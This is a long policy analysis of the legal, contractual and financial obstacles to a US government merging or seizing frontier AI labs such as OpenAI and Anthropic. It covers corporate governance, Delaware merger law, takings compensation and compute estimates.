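OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a merger at least once. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days it was discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Ilya Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, testified in 2025 that the idea failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Altman returned four days after he was fired, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

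Both companies are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. At each, a body with no ordinary profit motive chooses most or all of the directors. A president who wanted to put both companies under one management would have to persuade those bodies or get Congress to override them, and then deal with the companies' contracts.

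### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The structure dates from a recapitalization in October 2025 that gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped profits. Before later fundraising, the Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation keeps control whatever the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them at any time.

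A Delaware merger normally starts with the company's own board, so the Foundation can stop one by choosing directors who won't approve it. In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and its directors unanimously rejected the offer within four days. But only a few people would need to be persuaded, because seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the recapitalization.

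The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the recapitalization. They let it proceed in return for several commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before significantly changing its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

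A merger on equal terms would violate part of this agreement. Delaware required that the Foundation appoint all of the directors, which it could not do if Anthropic's trustees appointed half the combined company's board. Either attorney general could then sue, and both answer to state voters rather than to the White House. Officials could avoid the problem by having OpenAI buy Anthropic and leaving the Foundation in charge, but Anthropic's side would then have to give up all control.

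Microsoft can't appoint OpenAI's directors. Its main protection is a contract that the two companies revised in April 2026. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and can now sell its products through any cloud company. The revision made a merger easier, because the old terms would have conflicted with Anthropic's existing sales of Claude through Amazon and Google.

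Microsoft's remaining licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, would be harder to deal with. If Anthropic's researchers put their methods into an OpenAI model, Microsoft would argue that its licence covers the result. Amazon and Google would then have helped to pay for technology that a competitor could use. Lawyers could keep the labs as separate subsidiaries of a new parent and confine the licence to OpenAI, but then the researchers couldn't share code freely, which would defeat much of the purpose of merging.

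### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The prospectus warned that holders of these Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that give their holders control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The directors elected by the trust would therefore decide whether to send a merger agreement to the shareholders, and the founders could then approve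 or reject it by themselves.

The trust is hard to pressure. It has five seats, one of which was vacant in October, and the trustees choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 rescues, joined in June. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that before the share sale, nobody could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. The company's charter also required approval from large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

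The trust is entitled to a majority of the board's authorised seats, but in early October one of its four seats was empty. Its directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A government would probably do better to approach the founders before the trust.

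Money might not influence the founders much, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their 50.1% of the vote is cast in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If the government divided the founders, the public shareholders would therefore in effect decide on the merger, and they might well accept a high enough price. The founders' special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company, so a quarrel that drove five of them out would also change who controls Anthropic.

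Amazon and Google own large amounts of Anthropic's Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law requires a separate class vote on a charter amendment that would make that class's special rights worse, so a careful drafter would leave those rights unchanged.

Google's and Amazon's commercial agreements with Anthropic give them more influence. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's funding also depends on milestones, and Amazon limits its stake to 12%. If a merger withdrew Claude from the market, or an order took away Anthropic's chips, Anthropic could miss its targets and lose the funding.

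The two labs' investors overlap enough to reduce some of this resistance. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Both cloud companies would own part of a merged lab and might accept a deal if it protected their contracts.

### The ordinary steps in Delaware

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the same merger law applies to them. Antitrust clearance aside, an ordinary merger of two companies this size would go roughly as follows.

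| Step | Usual time | What a federal statute could do |
|---|---|---|
| Each board approves the merger agreement | Weeks or months of negotiation, then one meeting | Give a federal official the boards' powers |
| The companies prepare disclosures for shareholders and securities regulators | Two to four months, including at least 20 days' notice of the vote | Waive them |
| Each company's shareholders vote | A day | Abolish the vote |
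| The companies file a certificate of merger | Hours | Make the merger effective by law |
| Dissenting shareholders ask a court to value their shares | Up to 120 days to file, often years to finish | Substitute another way to claim compensation |

Musk's purchase of Twitter took six months from agreement to closing in 2022, even though he tried to withdraw. Mergers can be much faster when the same person controls both companies. In February 2026, SpaceX announced that it had already bought Musk's AI company, xAI. No one controls both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who are entitled to notice before a vote.

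The directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before approving a sale, which slows them down. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a sale after a two-hour meeting. Most large companies have since adopted charter terms that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a judge can still postpone a shareholder vote if the directors left out important facts.

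The duty of loyalty could cause more trouble in a government merger. If Anthropic's founders agreed to the deal and received seats on a national oversight committee, like the executives in *AI 2027*, other shareholders could accuse them of using their 50.1% to benefit themselves. The company could largely protect itself by getting approval from independent directors or from the other shareholders, though this would take longer.

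Directors of an ordinary company being sold for cash usually have to seek the best price. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom, since they also weigh the company's purpose and the people it affects. They could reasonably decide that a merger would make AI safer, or that it would put dangerous power in one place, and a Delaware judge would be reluctant to second-guess either decision. Shareholders can sue over how the directors weighed these interests, and in a listed company, owning $2 million of stock is enough to bring the case. Directors may also take a government threat into account.

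Shareholders who dislike the price can sometimes use appraisal, in which a judge sets the fair value of their shares. Appraisal doesn't delay a merger. Owners of listed shares usually can't use it if they receive shares in the surviving company, so most of Anthropic's public investors couldn't use it in an all-share deal. Amazon and Google probably could, because their Class N shares are unlisted.

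Congress could override nearly all of this, since a valid federal statute takes precedence over state corporate law. It has already let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation take over a failed bank and transfer its assets and debts "without any approval, assignment, or consent". Under a 2008 law, the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac likewise took over the powers of their directors and shareholders.

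Congress also created a railroad company, Conrail, out of several bankrupt ones. A special court ordered the transfers and settled the price years later. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act became law in January 1974, and a federal planning agency, the United States Railway Association, needed until July 1975 to finish its plan for which lines to keep. Congress then had to review and fund the plan before Conrail took over the lines in April 1976, so a simpler statute might work faster. But the railroads were bankrupt and their creditors had few alternatives, whereas Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand even before it sold shares to the public.

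An executive order can't do any of this by itself. The DPA doesn't replace a board or remove the need for a shareholder vote, so without a new statute, a president would have to persuade or frighten the directors into taking the steps Delaware law requires.

### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

When two Delaware corporations merge, the surviving company automatically inherits the other's debts and contracts. Lawyers often keep the acquired company as a subsidiary so that its contracts don't have to be transferred. But many contracts have a change-of-control clause, which lets a lender demand repayment or a supplier withdraw if someone new takes over the company.

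Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments on November 2, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion was due within a year of the end of September and that Anthropic expected to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030.

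*Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) attributes about $213.8 billion of the earlier total to arrangements with termination rights or with conditions that had to be met first. Anthropic also gets compute from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, under an agreement that either side can end on 90 days' notice (PitchBook, 2026). PitchBook estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. The agreement shows that labs will sell compute to rivals without a government order.

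OpenAI has large commitments of its own. By late 2025 it had agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and roughly $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. If those contracts are still close to their original size, a merged lab would have well over $1 trillion of obligations. It would probably want all the chips during a race to superintelligence. But it would have little use for two sales forces or two sets of consumer products, and the revenue from those products was supposed to pay for the chips.

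Anthropic's agreement with the chip designer Broadcom closely ties the company's chips to its debts. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, and Rijo found that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt rather than paying as it goes. The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". If the government took the chips, Anthropic would still owe the money on notes it had already issued.

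Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including the price of each group of chips and Google's revenue targets. Officials could demand the full versions under Title VII of the DPA, and would need to read them before issuing an order, because an overlooked clause could let a supplier withdraw or a lender demand early repayment.

Other companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres for the labs. In October 2025, banks led a financing of about $38 billion for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin where Oracle planned to serve OpenAI. Lenders in such deals depend on the tenant's rent for repayment and usually have a claim on the site. A merger wouldn't hurt them as long as the combined lab kept paying. If the lab abandoned a site it no longer needed, the owner could miss its loan payments and the lenders could take the property.

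Customers are easier to deal with, because most subscribers can leave within a month and the lab can change its terms. Large businesses often negotiate promises from the lab about privacy, prices and reliability. Those promises would still bind the merged lab, and the businesses would have a right to damages if the new management shut down Claude to free chips for training.

### Which federal orders excuse a breach

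A DPA order gives a supplier the best protection from liability, because section 707 covers anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines because military orders came first. Eastern sued and a jury awarded it about $25 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976. The court held that the protection covered informal government requests for priority as well as formal orders.

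If a cloud company gave Anthropic's chips to OpenAI on the president's instructions, it would be harder to say whether the order excused Anthropic from paying its own debts. Anthropic could argue that a missed payment to its lenders was an indirect result of the order, because it had lost the chips that earned its revenue. The lenders would reply that no order had forbidden Anthropic to pay them, and they would have the better argument while Anthropic still had cash.

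Export controls and other binding orders outside the DPA offer no such protection, so companies would have to rely on their contracts and ordinary contract law. Many contracts excuse delays caused by government action. Courts also generally excuse a company when a government order makes performance impracticable, provided the company wasn't at fault. A lab that helped negotiate the order would struggle to show that it wasn't at fault. This is a problem for the negotiated bargain in *AI 2027*, because creditors would say the companies chose to break their contracts.

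Outside the DPA, government pressure without an order excuses companies from very few contractual obligations. If officials used threats like Paulson's to persuade both boards to merge, every change-of-control clause in the companies' contracts would still apply.

Those harmed by an excused breach of contract may get nothing from the government either. In 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for the following year. Omnia, a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply, asked for compensation. The Supreme Court refused in 1923 because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. On that reasoning, a lab whose rented chips went to a competitor might have no claim against anyone.

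A lender with a claim on specific property is in a stronger position. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on unfinished Navy boats, which gave them the right to have the boats sold to recover what they were owed. The government then took ownership of the boats, which made the liens unenforceable. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking that entitled the suppliers to compensation. Banks with liens on a data centre could make the same argument if the government acquired the building. If the government only redirected the use of the chips, the banks would keep their liens and would have to pursue the owner.

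A new statute could cancel contracts more broadly, because the Constitution's ban on laws impairing contracts applies only to the states. Congress would still have to respect the Fifth Amendment. It would also have to consider that a merged lab would need the same banks and chip suppliers for its next data centre.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceX's AI division have simpler ownership than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's founders hold just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% at Meta. Musk controls SpaceX. Delaware requires a shareholder vote only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, and Alphabet's and Meta's labs fall well short of that. A president might need to persuade only one or two people at each company.

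Nobody can merge a lab until someone has decided what belongs to it. The parent company and the government would have to divide the researchers, code, patents and chips, then write licences for whatever both sides still needed. They would also have to arrange for the parent to keep providing services such as security and payroll. Even friendly separations take a long time. eBay announced in September 2014 that it would separate from PayPal, a payments business with its own brand and customers, and finished in July 2015.

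DeepMind may be the hardest lab to detach. Its founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. DeepMind's Gemini models now run in Google's search engine and many other Google products, on chips that Google designs and also supplies to outside customers. DeepMind is based in London, so Britain could review a transfer under its own national security law.

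Meta uses its chips and AI research for advertising and social networks as well as for its most advanced models. It also doesn't fully own all its data centres. In October 2025 it put its largest planned site, in Louisiana, into a $27 billion joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the site back. A government that took Meta's lab would get the researchers and perhaps a lease, and would have to negotiate with Blue Owl and the lenders for anything more.

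SpaceX's AI division would be easier to separate on paper, because it was an independent company, xAI, until February 2026. But if a government took the division's chips for a national project, Anthropic might already be using some of them.

TikTok is the closest recent example of Congress forcing a technology business away from its parent. A law of April 2024 required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of the app's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the new American joint venture didn't take over until January 2026, 21 months after the law passed. ByteDance licensed TikTok's recommendation algorithm to the venture instead of selling it.

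## What compensation for seized labs would cost

If the government seized a lab or its chips for public use, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners "just compensation". The rule covers shares, leases and trade secrets as well as land. At current prices, buying all of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost almost $3 trillion. Renting a million AI chips for a year would cost about a hundredth of that.

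### Taking first and paying later

A lawful taking needs authority from Congress. Without it, the owner can ask a judge to stop the seizure, as the steel companies did when President Truman seized their mills in 1952. Justice William Douglas, who ruled against Truman, reasoned that only Congress could authorise the seizure because only Congress can raise the money for compensation.

If a statute authorises the taking, the owner will struggle to get an injunction. The Supreme Court held in 1890 that the government can take possession before it pays, provided the owner has a reliable way to collect afterwards. The owner usually sues in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government and has no juries. Owners have six years to file. The Treasury pays awards from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no upper limit, so Congress doesn't have to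 vote on each payment.

The award is normally the property's fair market value on the date of the taking, meaning the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The owner also gets interest for any delay in payment, but no share of later gains. If the government took Anthropic in December and the lab built superintelligence in April, the shareholders would still get the company's December value plus any interest.

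### Losses during a temporary seizure

In most of the scenarios, the government would need the chips for months rather than permanently. Two cases from the 1940s seizures show what it might owe for temporary use.

In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and ran it until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Army offered rent for the building and machines, but in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the company could also claim compensation for any lasting damage to its customer base. When the government takes land permanently, it usually pays nothing for the business on it, because the owner can move. But Kimball couldn't sensibly buy a second laundry when the Army might return the first one the next year.

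A lab that lost its chips for five months would also lose customers to competitors that still had capacity. The government would argue that it had borrowed some machines, whereas the Army took a whole working business. The lab's claim would also depend on whether it owned the chips. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic relies more on rented cloud capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers itself. OpenAI could therefore have a much stronger claim than Anthropic under the same order.

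*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned operating losses. The government seized most of the country's coal mines in May 1943 because of a strike, and held Pewee's until October. Pewee's managers kept running the mine but had to pay a wage increase that the War Labor Board ordered. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government owed the company about $2,200 for the loss the increase caused. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned more broadly that a government that operates a business takes the profits and bears all the losses. The fifth, Stanley Reed, would have charged the government only for losses that its own decisions caused.

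That disagreement would change the compensation by billions of dollars at a lab that was already losing money. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are hard to compare. Under the four justices' view, a government that seized OpenAI would take on the whole loss, while under Reed's it would pay only for the additional losses it caused, such as the revenue lost by taking ChatGPT off the market.

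### Model weights as trade secrets

The government can copy a model's weights without taking the original, so the owner's loss is harder to define. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that labs can protect weights only as trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, and weights come from a mathematical training process.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be private property under the Fifth Amendment. Pesticide makers had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used it to approve competitors' products. The Court ruled that the EPA had to pay for using data a company had submitted when federal law guaranteed its secrecy.

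Other parts of the decision would help a government trying to give one lab's weights to another. The Court accepted that helping competitors could be a public use. It also refused to block the scheme, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. If Congress authorised a transfer of weights to OpenBrain, the lab that owned them could probably collect compensation but not stop the transfer. Congress could also require the lab to go through arbitration first, since the Court approved an arbitration system that the EPA itself oversaw.

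Musser found only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The statute, a Massachusetts law, required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and gave them no way to claim payment. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was unconstitutional. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys the property entirely. The other applied a test from the *Penn Central* case, which considers how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure.

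xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, has already argued in court that a disclosure law takes its trade secrets without compensation. In December 2025 it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to publish general information about their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. By June xAI had appealed. The ruling would do little to help a government that demanded a lab's model weights, since a complete copy plainly gives away the secret.

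### When the government pays nothing

Musser points out that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying. In wartime cases, the Supreme Court has applied this mostly to property the government destroyed or ordered owners to stop using. In December 1941, the Army demolished oil depots in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. The Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government owed nothing for the depots, but the Army had already paid for the fuel and vehicles it used.

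In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close, hoping their workers would move to more useful mines. The owners sued and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government hadn't taken possession of the mines or used them.

*Central Eureka* suggests a cheap way to consolidate compute. With suitable authority from Congress, the president could order a favoured lab's rivals to stop training, which might cost the government nothing. The rivals would have idle chips and would probably still owe rent on many of them. They and their cloud companies would be eager to find another customer, and the favoured lab could rent the chips on the open market. The rivals would argue that the government was really taking their chips for someone else, and officials' emails might prove it. But that argument would probably lead only to a claim for money several years later.

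### All of OpenAI and Anthropic

Judges usually treat a stock exchange price as good evidence of market value. On December 3, with Anthropic's shares at $119.90, Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company's value at $1.57 trillion. OpenAI has no public share price, but it reportedly raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Together that comes to:

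$1.57 trillion + $1.25 trillion = $2.82 trillion

Anthropic would cost more if the government also had to pay for shares that the company may have to issue later. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) included those potential shares and valued Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion on the same day, which would raise the total to $3.45 trillion. The same difference in counting explains why reports of Anthropic's first day of trading, when its shares closed at $97, gave different valuations. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company at $1.3 trillion, while Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) put it at $1.8 trillion. A court would probably choose a figure between the valuations with and without the potential shares, because people who hold options usually have to pay to turn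 them into shares.

The date matters almost as much. Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and reached $119.90 nine days later. The company had about 13.1 billion shares, so the government would have paid almost $500 billion less by seizing it at the lower price.

OpenAI's figure is less reliable because it comes from a private deal with a few investors. The labs inside larger companies have no market price of their own. Alphabet was worth $3.3 trillion on November 20 and SpaceX $1.9 trillion. The government wouldn't need to buy either parent company, but Google could demand payment for DeepMind and for the damage that losing it would do to its search engine and other products.

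### A year's rent for a million chips

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price based on actual deals with specialised cloud companies. A year has 8,760 hours, so one million H100s would cost:

1,000,000 chips × $2.74 × 8,760 hours = $24.0 billion

At the median advertised price of $3.53, the bill would be $30.9 billion. Newer chips cost more to rent, even adjusted for speed. A B200 does roughly 2.3 times as much computing as an H100, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put its rent at $9.52 an hour in late November. That is about $4.14 an hour per H100-equivalent, or $36.3 billion for the year.

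A crash programme might use far more than a million H100-equivalents. Ten million for five months, the time between the compute transfer and superintelligence in *AI 2027*, would cost between $100 billion and $151 billion, assuming someone could rent so many chips without driving up the price.

### A controlling stake

The obvious way to control both companies for less is to take 51% of the shares:

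51% × $2.82 trillion = $1.44 trillion

This would be a poor purchase, because the OpenAI Foundation would still control OpenAI, and Anthropic's trust and founders would still control Anthropic through their two special shares.

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the government could take just those two special shares. They carry no claim to Anthropic's profits, so compensation might be far below the company's market value, though not zero, because control is worth something. Courts generally base compensation on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would struggle to prove a large loss.

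Nobody has ever sold shares like these, so any price is a guess. If a judge valued control at 5% to 20% of the company's value, Anthropic's two shares would cost $79–314 billion. At OpenAI, the government could take the Foundation's stake and its power to appoint directors. The Foundation's original 26% would be worth $325 billion at the latest valuation, or less if later fundraising has diluted it. Control of both labs would then cost roughly $400–640 billion.

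Porcaro expects ordinary shareholders to sue but thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its prospectus warned that the trust might act against shareholders' financial interests. That argument works if the government keeps selling Claude and changes little else. But a warning that trustees might put safety before profit didn't tell investors that officials might move all the chips to a military project. If that happened, investors could reasonably claim for the lost value of the whole company.

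The government would also depend on the founders staying. If five of the seven resigned in protest, their special share would disappear after 90 days, and the government would lose the votes it had seized. To prevent this, Congress would have to override that term by statute.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies without paying, arguing that they had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that this would be plain confiscation, just as taking half of someone's house would be. Somin is very probably right about an outright seizure, but a negotiated stake of the kind President Trump has talked about would avoid the problem, since the companies would have agreed to it.

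The table compares these prices with the roughly $900 billion that Congress authorised for national defense in fiscal 2026 and the $700 billion it made available to the Treasury in 2008.

| What the government gets | Price | Compared with a year's defense budget | Compared with the 2008 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.82–3.45 trillion | 3.1–3.8 times | 4.0–4.9 times |
| 51% of the shares in both | $1.44 trillion | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
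| Control rights, at the guessed values | $400–640 billion | 44–71% | 57–91% |
| One million H100-equivalents for a year | $24–36 billion | 3–4% | 3–5% |

### Paying for hopes of superintelligence

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so investors value the company at about 23 times its annual revenue. They are paying for expected growth, and some presumably hope for superintelligence.

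The government's lawyers would argue that it shouldn't have to pay for those hopes. In *Olson v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court excluded value that depends on events that are possible but not reasonably probable. Shareholders would reply that the market price already reflects the chance that superintelligence never arrives, and that real buyers paid it. For listed shares, the shareholders have the better argument. The government would also have trouble calling superintelligence improbable, because it would probably have justified the seizure by telling another court that superintelligence was weeks away.

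Shareholders might even argue that the market price was too low. A willing buyer is supposed to know the relevant facts, and the public may not have known how good the lab's unreleased models were.

The government has a stronger argument against paying for value that its own actions created. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court let it exclude from compensation the part of a tugboat's price that came from its own wartime need for tugs. If Anthropic's shares rose because investors expected the company to become the national project, a court could subtract that increase. It could do the same if chip rents jumped after officials announced a huge order.

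### Rules that lower the price first

A government could also try to lower the price before buying. If export orders and safety rules cut Anthropic's share price by 30%, the company would cost about $470 billion less. But courts have a rule against this. In 1961 the Supreme Court called it "manifestly unjust" for a public authority to lower a property's value by threatening to take it, and then to benefit from the lower price.

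The hard part for shareholders would be proving that the rules were part of a plan to take the company. If Commerce Department officials issued another directive like the one in June and seized Anthropic a month later, a judge would probably ignore the resulting fall in price when setting compensation. But if Congress limited training at every lab for safety reasons and the government took one of them a year later, compensation would probably be based on the lower price. To prove there was a plan, shareholders would need internal government documents, which could take years to obtain.

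### The labs' future bills

The compensation would not include Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments, because the share price already reflects them. But the company would still owe the money after the government bought it. The part due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate. If the government took Claude off the market to free up chips, it would have to pay most of that sum with public money or let the company default.

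If the government took the chips and weights but not the company, the shareholders would own a business with enormous debts and little to sell. They would claim that the government had in effect taken everything. The government would answer that it pays only for the property it takes, not for the losses that result. Congress could avoid years of argument by setting a formula in advance, as it did when it guaranteed the railroads a return, though a lab could still ask a court for more.

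### Whether the bill would stop a president

In ordinary times, cost is a convincing reason to expect the government won't own the frontier labs. Congress would have to spend the equivalent of three years of the defense budget on two companies whose best researchers could resign the next day. The government still wouldn't own Google DeepMind, and it can get much of what it wants through contracts.

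The price is less of an obstacle in an emergency, and it would be unlikely to deter a president who believed that China was about to build superintelligence. In March 2020, less than three weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the Senate voted 96–0 for a relief law that cost about $2.2 trillion. In seizing the labs, the government would also gain valuable companies, at least while their staff stayed. If it paid later, interest at 4% on $2.82 trillion would cost about $113 billion a year, around an eighth of the defense budget.

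Renting costs so much less that money would rarely be the deciding problem, but the rent might be harder to fund than compensation. Officials generally can't sign a contract without an appropriation to cover it, so $24 billion of chip rentals would need funds immediately, whereas compensation for a seizure could come from the Judgment Fund years later. That might tempt a president to seize chips he could have rented, but a judge might then doubt that Congress had authorised a taking on that scale without setting aside any money. *AI 2027* avoids the problem by having OpenBrain buy its rivals' compute, mostly at its investors' expense.

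## Combining the chips, code and staff of rival labs

A president with the legal power and money to merge the labs would gain only what the combined lab could use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's four main American rivals together used about 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Moving most of that compute to OpenAI would have equaled about eight months of the company's normal growth. But much of it comes from chips that need different software, and the researchers who know how to use them could resign.

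### How much compute each lab uses

The figures below are from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute five labs use for research, training and running models for customers. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many basic calculations per second as the labs' chips.

| Lab | Best estimate, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main chips |
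|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | About half Amazon Trainium, the rest Nvidia and TPUs |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |

The evidence for OpenAI's figure is good. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending, which gives almost the same answer, 1.64 million.

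Most of the other labs are harder to measure. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had a reason to understate a competitor's capacity. For DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated how many chips Google owned, assumed that 69% of them were running and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind. DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Epoch AI describes its guess about how Meta divides its chips as "vibe-sy".

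In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that these five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the five labs' 6.1 million made up 38% of them. If chips take six months, 12 million were running, and the labs' share was about half.

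Google and Meta use many of the remaining chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents others to cloud customers. Smaller AI developers probably use a lot too, as do companies running freely downloadable models or building AI for video, biology and robotics. Some of the remaining chips are beyond the US government's reach. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates that Chinese users had about 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024. Almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

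### Rebuilding the jump from 20% to 50%

In *AI 2027*, the leading company's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50% when it buys about 60% of its American rivals' compute. Applying the same percentage to Epoch AI's figures, with OpenAI as the leader, gives:

1.74 million + 60% × 4.38 million = 4.37 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI's compute would grow 2.5 times, the same increase as in the scenario, but its share of the world total would rise only from 11% to 27%. To reach 50%, it would need all of its rivals' compute and nearly 2 million more H100-equivalents from elsewhere, such as Google's cloud customers or Meta's advertising systems.

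The scenario's percentages could be about right by November 2027, when the fictional transfer takes place. In 2025, OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's tripled. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI's share would reach 19% at the end of 2027. Dean expected OpenAI, if it led, to have 20% by then and the other four labs to have 45% between them. Transferring 60% of the other labs' compute to OpenAI would then raise its share to 47%.

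The 2.5-fold gain is less certain than its match with the scenario suggests. If OpenAI's compute were at the top of its estimated range and every rival's at the bottom, the same transfer would multiply OpenAI's compute by only 1.8. In the opposite case, it would multiply it by 4.2. The gain also depends on which lab is the leader, because a smaller lab gains proportionately more. If Anthropic had been the leader, it would have had 3.5 times its own compute.

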